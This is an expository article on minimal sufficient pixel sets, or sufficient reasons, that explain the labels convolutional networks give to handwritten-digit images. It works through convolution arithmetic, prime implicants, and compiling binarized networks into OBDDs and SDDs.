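# Minimal sufficient pixel sets in convolutional image classifiers

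## Images, pixels and convolutional classifiers

A minimal sufficient pixel set is a group of pixels in an image whose values guarantee the label a classifier gives that image. The label stays the same whatever values the other pixels take, and dropping any pixel from the group would lose that guarantee. Weaker versions let the other pixels vary only a little, or only in realistic ways. Researchers also call such a set a sufficient reason, and they compute it to explain why a neural network labelled an image as it did. Much of the work concerns convolutional networks, a type of neural network long used for images, and handwritten digits are the usual test case. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, showed that three of the 256 pixels in an image of a zero were enough to guarantee the label one small network gave it.

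### Images as lists of numbers

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds a number for its brightness. Writing the rows one after another turns the grid into a list. A 16×16 image becomes a list of 256 numbers and a 28×28 image a list of 784.

A pixel's domain is the set of values it can take. A pixel in a black-and-white image has only two, 0 and 1. In an image of a digit, 1 stands for ink and 0 for background. Grey-scale files usually store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers commonly rescale to between 0 and 1. Colour photographs need three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. The domain matters for sufficiency because "whatever values the other pixels take" means two possibilities for each pixel of a black-and-white image and a whole range for each pixel of a grey-scale one.

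A classifier is a function from such lists to labels. For digits, the labels are usually the ten numerals, though some experiments use only two, such as "zero" and "one". The function labels every list in its domain, including lists that depict nothing, and a digit classifier of this kind has no label for "not a digit".

### From pixels to a label

Neural networks are classifiers built from many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and another number, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function, the activation. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network correctly labels most of a large collection of example images. The weights and biases stay fixed after training, so the same image always gets the same label.

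Each neuron in the first layer of a convolutional network takes a small window of the image as input, and all of these neurons share one small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe the operation as sliding the filter across the image. At each position, the computer multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath it and sums the results. The sums form a new, smaller grid. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues built an early network of this type at AT&T Bell Laboratories. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, they explain that they shared the weights because a pattern worth detecting in one part of a digit is probably worth detecting in other parts too. Because of this sharing, the network's 98,442 connections required only 2,578 independent parameters, meaning weights and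 biases that training could set separately.

The patch below, from a black-and-white image, illustrates the arithmetic. It contains a stroke that runs downwards and shifts one column to the right in the middle row. The filter has positive weights in its middle column and negative weights on either side, so it gives a high sum where a vertical stroke passes through the centre of the window.

```
patch             filter

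0 1 0 0 0         -1  2 -1
0 1 0 0 0         -1  2 -1
0 1 1 0 0         -1  2 -1
0 0 1 0 0
0 0 1 0 0
```

With the filter in the top left corner, the first row of the window is 0, 1, 0, which contributes (−1 × 0) + (2 × 1) + (−1 × 0) = 2. The second row also contributes 2. The third row is 0, 1, 1 and contributes 2 − 1 = 1, for a total of 5. If the bias is −2, the result is 3. The filter then moves two pixels to the right, and the calculation repeats. The distance it moves is called the stride. With a stride of 2, the filter fits in four positions on a 5×5 patch.

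| Position of the filter | Weighted sum | With bias of −2 | Step activation | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Top right | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | −3 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns of the table apply two different activations to the same totals. A step activation outputs 1 if the weighted sum plus bias is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, outputs max(0, z) for a total z, so it replaces negative totals with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU is the usual choice in convolutional networks. The step function discards more information, but it is useful for proving things about a network because, if the pixels are all 0 or 1 and every activation is a step, every number passed from one layer to the next is also 0 or 1. Shi and colleagues got their network into this form by training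 it with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation, and then replacing the sigmoid with the step function.

The lower half of the stroke does not show up in the table because it runs along the edge of both lower windows and never through the middle of one. A filter moving one pixel at a time would have detected it, again with a sum of 5. Larger strides save computation and shrink the grid, but they can miss parts of the image in this way.

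Dumoulin and Visin calculate the width of the new grid as (i − k)/s, rounded down, plus 1, where i is the width of the image in pixels, k is the width of the filter and s is the stride. The network of Shi and colleagues slides a 3×3 filter over a 16×16 image at stride 2. Since (16 − 3)/2 is 6.5, which rounds down to 6, the new grid is 7×7. A second layer slides a 2×2 filter over that grid, also at stride 2, and produces a 3×3 grid.

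Because of the rounding, the 2×2 filter never covers the seventh row and column of the 7×7 grid, so the network has no connection to any pixel beyond the thirteenth row or column of the image. Only 13 × 13 = 169 pixels can influence the label, and the other 87 can take any value in any image without changing it. Shi and colleagues found a band of unused pixels along the right and bottom borders.

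At least one fully connected layer follows the convolutions. Each neuron in it takes all the numbers from the layer before, each with its own weight. A network that separates two digits can end in a single neuron. In Shi and colleagues' network, that neuron has a step activation and outputs 1 for "one" and 0 for "zero". A network for all ten digits ends in ten neurons, one for each class, and each produces a score (often called a logit). The label is the class with the highest score. If the "seven" neuron gives 4.1, the "one" neuron 3.8 and all others less, the label is "seven", and it would still be "seven" if the first score fell to 3.9. Guaranteeing a label therefore means guaranteeing that its score stays the highest. For an image of a seven, *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) requires the score for "seven" to exceed every other score on every image under consideration.

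Ordinary digit classifiers are larger than the one Shi and colleagues studied, though still small by modern standards. The network in *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) takes a 28×28 grey-scale image. It has two layers of 5×5 filters with ReLU, each followed by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each 2×2 block. The resulting 256 numbers pass through fully connected layers of 128 and 84 neurons and then to the ten scores. Only about 2,600 of the network's 47,154 parameters belong to the filters and their biases, because each filter uses the same few weights at every position.

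### USPS and MNIST

Two collections of handwritten digits supply most of the examples. The older one, USPS, is named after the United States Postal Service. According to Le Cun and colleagues, it consists of 9,298 digits from zip codes on mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, written by many people with many kinds of pens and widely varying care. Postal Service contractors had cut the zip codes into separate digits, not always cleanly, and some of the images are ambiguous or mislabelled. The digits were originally black and white and typically about 40 by 60 pixels. Shrinking them to 16×16 produced shades of grey, since several original pixels could fall into one new pixel. Shi and colleagues converted the greys back to black and white, so each image has 256 pixels with two possible values each.

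MNIST is larger and more common. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, assembled 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images from digits written by Census Bureau employees and high-school students. They scaled each digit to fit a 20×20 box, which again introduced greys, and centred it in a 28×28 image, so a typical image has a wide blank margin. MNIST is old but remains a standard test for methods that explain networks with proofs. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses it alongside GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs.

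Both collections keep a test set separate from the training images. Test accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong. USPS has 7,291 handwritten digits for training and 2,007 for testing. Stanford, which hosts a copy, warns that the test set is notoriously difficult and rates an error of 2.5% as excellent. On MNIST, LeCun and colleagues list an error of 12% for a linear classifier with no hidden layers, and between 0.8% and 0.95% for LeNet-5, a convolutional network from 1998. Different people wrote the training and test digits in MNIST, so high test accuracy shows that a network copes with unfamiliar handwriting. But accuracy is an average over pictures of digits, and we can learn very little from it about what the network does with any other input.

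### How many images there are

Only a tiny fraction of possible input images show digits. Each of the 256 pixels in a black-and-white USPS image can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^256 possible images, or about 10^77. A computer checking a billion billion images per second would need more than 10^51 years to go through them all. Excluding the 87 pixels that cannot affect the network of Shi and colleagues leaves 2^169 images, which is still too many to check. There are 2^784 possible black-and-white images of MNIST's size, or about 10^236, and 2^6272 with 256 shades of grey.

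Almost all of these images look like television static. Setting each pixel by a coin toss produces about half ink and half background, scattered in specks, whereas neighbouring pixels in a drawn digit mostly have the same value. The same holds for photographs. *Recomposed realities* (2025) puts the number of one-megapixel grey-scale images at 2^8,000,000 and notes that most random ones would be meaningless noise. *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021) likewise describes natural images as a small part of the space of colour images.

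For digits, we can roughly quantify "almost all". Statistical models can learn which images are likely to occur in MNIST, and a standard measure of their success is the average amount of information needed to specify a new digit under the model. *PixelVAE* (2016) reports about 79 nats per black-and-white image (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). This is equivalent to the uncertainty in choosing among e^79, or about 10^34, equally likely images. If we take this as the number of images that resemble MNIST digits, they make up around one in 10^202 of the possible images. The estimate is crude, since plenty of legible digits would look unlike anything in MNIST, but even multiplying it by a trillion several times over would leave digits a tiny fraction of the possible images.

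Suppose we take a black-and-white USPS zero, fix ten of its pixels and let the other 246 vary. There are 2^246 images that share those ten values. Nearly all of them look like static, and practically none appear in the training data of a network trained on digits, but the network still assigns a label to every one. Can a few pixel values determine the label for all the images that share them?

The more familiar way to explain a classification is a heat map, or saliency map, which scores each pixel's relevance to the label (*AGOP as Explanation*, 2026). Wang and colleagues point out that these maps come with no mathematical guarantee about when the label would change. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that with SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common scoring methods, a score of zero does not in general mean that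 changing the pixel would leave the network's output unchanged.

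## What it means for some pixels to guarantee a label

Take an image x that a network labels c, and pick out some of its pixels. This group S is a sufficient pixel set if every image that agrees with x on S also gets the label c. The pixels outside S are the free pixels. They can take any values in their domains, even values that turn the picture into static or into a drawing of another digit. If f is the function the network computes, S is sufficient when:

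```
for every image z:  if z_i = x_i for all pixels i in S,  then f(z) = c
```

The guarantee is unrestricted because z ranges over every possible image. Weaker kinds of sufficiency consider only some images, such as those close to x. The guaranteed label is the one the network outputs, even if it is wrong. For example, if the network labels an image of a seven as a one, some set of pixels in that image guarantees the label "one".

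The set of all pixels is always sufficient, because the only image that agrees with x everywhere is x itself. This gives no information about the network, so researchers look for sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a sufficient pixel set that stops being sufficient if any one of its pixels becomes free. A smallest sufficient reason has the fewest pixels of all the sufficient reasons for the image. Every image has at least one sufficient reason, which can be found by starting with all the pixels and discarding unneeded ones, one at a time, until every remaining pixel is needed for the guarantee.

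### A network with five pixels

A network small enough to check by hand shows how a few pixels can guarantee a label. Its input is five black-and-white pixels, a to e, and it has two hidden neurons and one output neuron. All three neurons use the step activation, so each switches on when its total is 0 or more.

```
h1     = step(3a + b + c − 2)
h2     = step(d − e − 1)
output = step(2·h1 + 2·h2 − 2)
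```

The weight of 3 on pixel a is enough to overcome the bias of −2, so h1 is 1 whenever a is 1. Pixels b and c each have a weight of 1, so when a is 0, both must be 1 to switch h1 on. The total for h2 reaches 0 when d is 1 and e is 0, and is negative otherwise. The output neuron is on when at least one hidden neuron is on, so the network computes a OR (b AND c) OR (d AND NOT e).

Consider the image with a = b = c = d = 1 and e = 0, which gets the label 1. Suppose we fix only a. Because a has a weight of 3, the total for h1 is at least 3 + 0 + 0 − 2 = 1 for any values of b and c, so h1 is 1. The total for the output neuron is then 2 + 2·h2 − 2 = 2·h2, which cannot be negative. The label is therefore 1 for any values of b, c, d and e.

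The same calculation works for other sets. For each one, we give the free pixels the values that make a neuron's total as low as possible, then check whether the total still reaches 0.

| Pixels held at their values | Lowest total for h1 | Lowest total for h2 | Label guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | −2 | yes |
| b, c | 0 | −2 | yes |
| d, e | −2 | 0 | yes |
| b alone, or c alone | −1 | −2 | no |
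| d alone, or e alone | −2 | −1 | no |
| b, d | −1 | −1 | no |

The sufficient reasons are {a}, {b, c} and {d, e}. There are no others, because a set that contains none of these three leaves free a, at least one of b and c, and at least one of d and e, and those pixels can then switch both hidden neurons off. Only {a} is a smallest sufficient reason. The pair {d, e} also has no unnecessary pixels, since neither is enough without the other, but it is larger. It includes a blank pixel, e, and the label depends on e being 0 as much as on d being 1, so the absence of ink can be part of a reason.

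For a single neuron that outputs 1, this method finds a smallest reason. We sort the pixels by how far changing each one could lower the total, then fix them one by one, starting with the largest effect, until the lowest possible total reaches 0. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) gives an algorithm for classifiers of this kind that runs in log-linear time, about as long as it takes to sort the pixels.

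Hidden layers make guarantees harder to detect. The two hidden neurons in the example take different pixels as input, so the only way to guarantee the label 1 is to fix one of those neurons. When neurons share pixels, a label can be guaranteed even though no hidden neuron is fixed. Suppose one neuron is on exactly when pixel p is ink, another is on exactly when p is blank, and the output is 1 when either is on. The output is then always 1, even if p is left free and neither neuron is fixed. Neighbouring windows in a convolutional network often overlap, so most of its neurons share pixels, and checking neurons one at a time can miss a guarantee.

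### Many sets, many reasons, many images

Adding pixels to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. Every image that agrees with x on both a and d also agrees with x on a, and all images that agree with x on a have the right label. Of the 32 sets of pixels in the five-pixel image, 23 are sufficient, but only three are sufficient reasons.

A sufficient set can be tested for being a sufficient reason by freeing each of its pixels in turn while holding the others fixed. If the guarantee fails every time, the set is a sufficient reason, because freeing more pixels at once would also break the guarantee. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues use this test in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* and show that it no longer works if the guarantee only has to hold for most images instead of every image. In one of their examples, removing all three features at once preserves the weaker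 guarantee, but removing any one of them alone breaks it.

An image can have an enormous number of sufficient reasons. For example, suppose a single neuron takes 256 pixels as input, with every weight equal to 1 and a bias of −128, so that it outputs 1 when at least half the pixels are ink. If the image is all ink, any 128 pixels form a smallest sufficient reason, and there are about 6 × 10^75 such sets. Real classifiers can also have many sufficient reasons, and which one is found depends partly on the search. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, found visibly different reasons for the same handwritten digit when they changed the order in which their program tried to discard pixels. When the program started at the top left corner, the pixels it kept were mostly in the lower part of the image.

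A reason that fixes fewer pixels is a stronger claim because it guarantees the label of more images. If an image has n black-and-white pixels and a reason fixes k of them, it guarantees the label of all 2^(n−k) images that share those k values, so each extra pixel in a reason halves the number of images it covers. In the five-pixel network, {a} covers 16 of the 32 possible images, while {b, c} and {d, e} cover 8 each. Allowing for overlaps, the three reasons cover 23 images, which are all the images the network labels 1. A reason that fixes three pixels out of 256 covers 2^253 images, or one in eight of all black-and-white images of that size. Hardly any of those images look like digits, so such a guarantee is mostly about how the network labels random noise.

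The share is much smaller for grey-scale images, because fixing a pixel means fixing its exact shade. With 256 shades, fixing three pixels leaves only one image in 256^3, or about 17 million. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes a more general kind of sufficient reason, which can restrict a feature to several values instead of one. For example, a medical classifier's decision might be guaranteed by a patient having diabetes and blood type A or B, while the ordinary reason would mention only her own type, A. For a pixel, the condition could be a shade of at least 200. The two kinds of reason are the same when every pixel is black or white.

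### Sufficient, necessary and important pixels

A pixel can be sufficient without being necessary. In the five-pixel image, a guarantees the label 1, but if we switch a off and leave the rest alone, the label is still 1 because of b and c. No pixel in this image is necessary. In the image with b = c = 1 and the other three pixels at 0, the only sufficient reason is {b, c}, and switching off either pixel changes the label.

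*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines a necessary characteristic as one that appears in every sufficient reason for a decision. It proves that, with two-valued features, changing any one necessary characteristic always changes the decision, although changing two together may leave it unchanged. Conversely, if changing one pixel alone can change the label, that pixel must belong to every sufficient set, because any set without it would leave it free to change. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) uses this fact to find pixels that no explanation can leave out. Such a pixel is the simplest case of a contrastive set, a set of pixels whose values can be changed so that the label changes.

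Darwiche and Hirth use an imaginary college admissions system to show why a sufficient reason should not be read as a necessary one. An applicant called Robin has passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, is applying for the first time and comes from a rich hometown. The exam, the grades and the hometown together are one sufficient reason for admitting Robin. There are four others, two of which do not involve the hometown, so Robin would have been admitted from a poor hometown too. Someone who saw only the first reason might wrongly conclude that the hometown was decisive. Darwiche and Hirth also prove that if a feature appears in any sufficient reason, there are two possible applicants who differ only in that feature and receive different decisions. Likewise, if a pixel appears in a sufficient reason, changing that pixel alone would change the label of some image, though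 perhaps not the one being explained.

Importance scores give each pixel a separate number, so they cannot show which pixels together guarantee a label. One simple score for the five-pixel network is the number of the 32 images whose label changes when we flip a given pixel. It is 18 for a and 6 for each of the others. The score correctly identifies a as the most influential pixel, but b, c, d and e tie, so it does not show that {b, c} guarantees the label while {b, d} does not. SHAP scores for the image, calculated with all 32 images as equally likely, would also tie these four pixels, because {b, c} and {d, e} have interchangeable roles in the formula.

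Other explanation methods also return sets of features, but without the guarantee. Darwiche and Hirth regard two popular ones, LIME and Anchors, as approximations to sufficient reasons. An approximation may leave out a feature the guarantee needs or include features it doesn't need. The first error can give opposite decisions the same explanation. In an example from Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, a bank tells one customer that it refused his loan because of his age range and income range, and tells another that it approved hers for the same reasons. They report that earlier studies found explanations compatible with conflicting predictions in up to 99.7% of cases for some datasets and models. This can't happen with sufficient reasons, because a reason for "zero" and a reason for "one" must disagree on at least one pixel. Otherwise, some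 image would contain both and would need two labels.

### From prime implicants to classifiers

In logic, this idea is called an implicant, a combination of variable values that makes a formula true regardless of the other variables. An implicant is prime if no smaller part of it would do the same. *The Problem of Simplifying Truth Functions* (Quine, 1952) uses prime implicants to reduce logical formulas to simpler equivalents. Edward McCluskey developed the method further in 1956, and engineers used it to design circuits with fewer parts. Researchers in artificial intelligence later applied prime implicants to fault diagnosis, where the variables record which components of a device are working.

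The prime implicants for the label 1 in the five-pixel network are a, (b AND c) and (d AND NOT e). These depend only on the function, whereas a sufficient reason also depends on the image, because it is a prime implicant that the image satisfies. Our example image satisfies all three. The blank image gets the label 0 and has two sufficient reasons, {a, b, d} and {a, c, d}. One pixel can therefore be enough to guarantee one label in a network where guaranteeing the other takes three.

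In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) introduced PI-explanations, which use prime implicants to explain individual classifications. Their classifier was a simple probabilistic model that predicted the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. One Republican's voting record had 30 PI-explanations, and the two shortest involved nine votes each. With those nine votes fixed, the classifier predicts "Republican" for all 128 combinations of the other seven. All three researchers later worked with Weijia Shi on the digit network that needs only three pixels.

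Ignatiev and colleagues came to the same notion through abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to assumptions that would account for it. Here the observation is the label and the assumptions are the feature values. Their method works for any model that a solver can handle as a set of constraints, including ReLU networks with grey-scale inputs. They trained four small neural networks on the same House votes and explained the networks' answers for the same Republican. Each reason they found contained only three to five votes. They suggested that neural networks might generalise better than the earlier classifier, but short reasons are weak evidence of that, because a network that answered "Republican" to everything would need no votes to guarantee its answer.

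Darwiche and Hirth introduced the name "sufficient reason" for PI-explanations in 2020, and "abductive explanation" is a third name for the same thing. In this literature, "minimal" usually describes a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any pixel is removed, and "minimum" describes one with the fewest pixels, but some papers use all three names for either kind or for any sufficient set.

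| Source | Sufficient pixel set | Sufficient reason | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shih and colleagues | no special name | PI-explanation | shortest PI-explanation |
| Ignatiev and colleagues | explanation | minimal or subset-minimal explanation | minimum or cardinality-minimal explanation |
| Darwiche and Hirth | no special name | sufficient reason | no special name |
| Bassan and Katz | explanation, abductive explanation | minimal explanation | minimum explanation, PI-explanation |
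| Marques-Silva and Ignatiev | weak abductive explanation | abductive explanation | cardinality-minimal explanation |
| Arenas and colleagues | sufficient reason | minimal sufficient reason | minimum sufficient reason |

Shih and colleagues also define a "minimum-cardinality explanation", which differs from a smallest sufficient reason. For an image with the label 1, it keeps as few ink pixels as possible and makes all the others blank, while preserving that label. In the five-pixel image, d alone would qualify, because a picture with ink only at d gets the label 1. But d is not a sufficient reason, since adding ink at e can change the label to 0.

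The difference in size between minimal and minimum sufficient reasons can be as large as we like. If we replaced b AND c in the example with a condition on a hundred pixels, an image with ink at a and at all hundred pixels would have one sufficient reason with a hundred pixels and another with one. The difference was modest in the small tables of data that Ignatiev and colleagues tested. For House votes, the minimal explanations they found averaged 4.56 features and the minimum ones 3.46. For a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, the averages were 11.42 and 9.39. They could not make the comparison for MNIST because their program found no minimum explanations within an hour.

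Shi and colleagues define a PI-explanation as the smallest subset of pixels that makes the rest irrelevant, though they then present the "shortest" PI-explanations for their two example digits. Their three pixels are therefore a smallest sufficient reason, meaning that no set of one or two pixels from that image would guarantee the label "zero".

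## Turning a network into a logic circuit

To show that three pixels guarantee a label, Shi and colleagues had to rule out exceptions among 2^253 images. They rewrote the network as a logic circuit, which was possible because its input pixels and neuron outputs are all 0 or 1. Three kinds of gate are enough to build any Boolean function, which is a function that turns 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. An and-gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an or-gate outputs 1 when at least one is, and an inverter swaps 0 and 1.

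Knowledge compilation, a branch of artificial intelligence, studies how to convert Boolean functions into forms that make hard questions about them easy to answer. The compiler may take a long time, but it runs only once, and answering each later question takes time roughly proportional to the size of the circuit. Shi and colleagues compile each neuron separately, connect the resulting circuits as the neurons are connected, and then compile the combined circuit.

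### Compiling one neuron

Their example is a neuron with three inputs, which outputs 1 when

```
1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52
```

| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

If C is 0, either A or B is enough to switch the neuron on. If C is 1, it takes both. The exact weights no longer matter once we know this, and a neuron that tests A + B − C ≥ 1 computes the same function.

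An ordered binary decision diagram, or OBDD, reaches the same outputs by looking at one input at a time, always in the same order. Each step is a node with two exits, one for 0 and one for 1. With the order A, B, C, the diagram for this neuron has four nodes:

| Node | Input | If it is 0 | If it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | go to node 2 | go to node 3 |
| 2 | B | output 0 | go to node 4 |
| 3 | B | go to node 4 | output 1 |
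| 4 | C | output 1 | output 0 |

A full decision tree would need seven nodes: one for A, two for B and four for C. The diagram is smaller because some paths end early and two paths share node 4. When A and B are both 1, for example, the output is 1 whatever C is, so the path ends without testing C. The paths that share node 4 are the ones where only one of A and B is 1. If A is 0 and B is 1, the sum so far is 0.95, so the neuron outputs 1 when −1.05C ≥ −0.43. If A is 1 and B is 0, the condition is −1.05C ≥ −0.63. Both conditions hold when C is 0 and fail when C is 1, so one node can serve both paths despite the different thresholds.

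This merging works for any neuron. Setting some of the inputs leaves a smaller neuron, or sub-neuron, over the remaining inputs. The values we choose affect only its threshold, not its weights. Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche used this fact in a 2003 algorithm for naive Bayes classifiers, which are simple probabilistic models, and Shi and colleagues apply the algorithm to neurons. It adds one input at a time and merges nodes whose sub-neurons compute the same function.

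For a neuron with n inputs and arbitrary real weights, the diagram has O(2^(n/2)) nodes, or at most a constant multiple of 2^(n/2). The exponent is n/2 rather than n because the diagram is narrow at both ends. After i inputs there are at most 2^i paths, so there are few nodes near the top. Near the bottom, the r remaining inputs have at most 2^r different sums, and two thresholds that fall between the same neighbouring sums give the same function, so there are at most 2^r + 1 different sub-neurons. The diagram is therefore widest around the middle, where both limits are close to 2^(n/2).

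For a neuron with nine inputs, 2^(n/2) is about 23, and for one with 256 it is about 3 × 10^38. Convolution limits each neuron in Shi and colleagues' digit network to at most nine inputs, so they could compile every neuron exactly, without rounding any weights.

### Integer weights and the precision experiment

A neuron that takes all 256 pixels directly needs another method. If its weights w and threshold T are whole numbers, the diagram has only O(nW) nodes, where n is the number of inputs and W is |T| plus the sum of all the |w|. Shi and colleagues prove this by counting thresholds. Fixing some of the inputs leaves a sub-neuron over the rest, and sub-neurons over the same remaining inputs differ only in their thresholds. At each of the n stages, the threshold can take at most 2W relevant values, so there are at most 2nW different sub-neurons. The compiler can lay them out in a table with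 a row for each input and a column for each threshold. Setting an input to 0 leads to the same column in the next row, and setting it to 1 leads to a column in that row shifted by the input's weight. Each cell takes constant time to fill in, so the whole construction takes O(nW) time.

To use this on a trained neuron, we multiply its weights and threshold by a constant and drop the digits after the decimal point. Multiplying the example by 10 gives 11A + 9B − 10C ≥ 5, which has the same eight outputs as the original, and W is 35. Multiplying by 100 instead drops no digits, and W is 367. Each extra digit of precision makes W about ten times larger, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of digits.

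Shi and colleagues tested how numerical precision affects a neuron's accuracy and the size of its compiled diagram. They trained a single neuron with 256 inputs to tell zeros from ones in the USPS images and averaged the results over ten random seeds. The neuron labelled 98.6% of test images correctly with two digits of precision and about 97.8% with one. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits of precision, and at five digits all ten compilations ran out of memory. Averages over all 45 pairs of digit classes followed a similar pattern.

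Rounding therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, but a rounded neuron is a different classifier, and any guarantee we compute from its diagram applies to the rounded version. On images that look like static, the two versions could disagree more often than we would expect from the accuracy figures. Someone who wants exact guarantees after rounding can get them by using the rounded network as the classifier too.

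No algorithm can keep the diagrams small for every neuron. *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (2025) cites a proof that some functions of this form have only OBDDs of exponential size, and concludes that efficient compilation requires approximation. Shih and colleagues had already shown that compiling a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also quickly solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method.

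The proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Suppose a classifier has one input for each number. It adds the number if the input is 1, subtracts it if the input is 0, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. Flipping every input reverses the sign of the total, so positive and negative totals come in pairs. Exactly half the input settings therefore output 1, unless some total is zero, which means the list can be split equally. In that case, fewer than half do. For the numbers 3, 1 and 2, which can be split equally because 3 = 1 + 2, only three of the eight settings give a positive total. For 3, 1 and 1, which have no equal split, four do. Counting the settings that output 1 is easy with an OBDD, so a fast compiler would let us solve the splitting problem quickly.

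### Connecting the neurons

An OBDD node that tests input X and leads to f1 if X is true and f0 if X is false is equivalent to the circuit (X AND f1) OR (NOT X AND f0). Replacing every node this way turns each neuron's OBDD into a circuit, whose output is then an input to the circuits in the next layer. In the five-pixel network from earlier, the first hidden neuron becomes a OR (b AND c), the second becomes d AND NOT e, and the output neuron becomes an OR gate that takes these two results as inputs.

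The connected circuit always gives the same label as the network, and its size is only the sum of the sizes of its parts, but questions about it can still be hard to answer. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of this general kind ever outputs its positive label. The proof turns any logical formula made of clauses, such as (p OR q) AND (NOT p OR r), into a small network. One neuron per clause switches on when that clause is true, and the output neuron switches on only if all of them do. The network can output the positive label exactly when some setting of the variables satisfies the formula, and deciding whether such a setting exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

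Questions about a circuit are easier to answer if it has the right structure. The two most important properties here apply to circuits with inverters only at the inputs. Any circuit can be converted to that form while at most doubling in size.

The first property is decomposability. A circuit is decomposable if the parts that feed into an and-gate never share a variable. This makes it easy to find out whether any input produces the output 1, because we can check each part separately without the setting that satisfies one part interfering with another. Separate checks can fail when parts share a variable. For example, p and NOT p can each be true, but they can't both be true at once. Circuits made by connecting convolutional neurons usually aren't decomposable, since the neurons share pixels.

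The second property is determinism, which requires that at most one input of an or-gate is 1 at any time. A circuit with both properties makes it easy to count the inputs that produce the output 1. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) explains how to do this by working upwards through the circuit, multiplying at and-gates and adding at or-gates. Multiplying is correct because the parts of an and-gate share no variables, and adding is correct because no input is counted twice. The branches of each or-gate must also mention the same variables, a condition called smoothness. A compiler can add missing variables without changing the function.

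OBDDs have both properties. This one is for the five-pixel network, and each node has a count that covers only the pixels from that node onwards.

| Node | Pixel | If it is 0 | If it is 1 | Settings that give label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | go to node 2 | label 1 | 23 of 32 |
| 2 | b | go to node 4 | go to node 3 | 7 of 16 |
| 3 | c | go to node 4 | label 1 | 5 of 8 |
| 4 | d | label 0 | go to node 5 | 1 of 4 |
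| 5 | e | label 1 | label 0 | 1 of 2 |

We fill in the last column from the bottom. At node 2, for example, setting b to 0 skips pixel c, which can take either value, so this branch contributes 2 × 1 = 2. Setting b to 1 contributes the 5 from node 3. The final count of 23 matches the number of images we found earlier by hand. For a network with 256 pixels, counting this way takes one pass through its diagram instead of testing 2^256 images.

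### From the connected circuit to an SDD

Shi and colleagues compile the connected circuit into a sentential decision diagram (SDD), which has stronger versions of both properties. An OBDD branches on the value of one variable, whereas an SDD can branch on whole formulas. At each branching point, exactly one of several formulas is true, and it determines which smaller diagram gives the answer. An SDD for the five-pixel network could start with two branches. If a OR (b AND c) is true, the label is 1. Otherwise, the label is the value of d AND NOT e.

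A binary tree with the variables as its leaves controls which variables appear on each side of a branching point in an SDD. If the tree puts a single variable on the left at every step, the SDD is an OBDD. Some functions have SDDs exponentially smaller than any OBDD. Darwiche notes that the choice of tree alone can change a diagram's size from linear to exponential.

The compiler works from the pixels up to the label, starting with a tiny SDD for each pixel. At every gate, it combines the SDDs of the gate's inputs into a new one. Inverting an SDD takes time proportional to its size, and joining two SDDs of sizes s and t with AND or OR takes O(s × t) time. Each step is therefore fast relative to the size of its inputs, but the SDDs can keep growing. If every join produced a result as large as the bound allows, combining twenty SDDs of size 10 would give one of size 10^20.

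These bounds don't predict whether a particular network will compile. Shi and colleagues' networks did, and the SDD for the one that separates zeros from ones has 5,900 nodes. Test accuracy is a poor guide to circuit size, since two of their networks with the same architecture and similar accuracies compiled to circuits of 1,298 and 203 nodes.

### Reading off a shortest reason

A compiled diagram makes it easy to check whether a set of pixels is sufficient. We start at the top and follow only the exit that matches the image at each fixed pixel, but both exits at each free pixel. The set is sufficient if we can never reach the other label. In the five-pixel image with a = b = c = d = 1 and e = 0, fixing a leads straight to label 1, so {a} is sufficient. If we fix b and d instead, the image with a = 0, c = 0 and e = 1 follows nodes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to label 0, so {b, d} is not sufficient.

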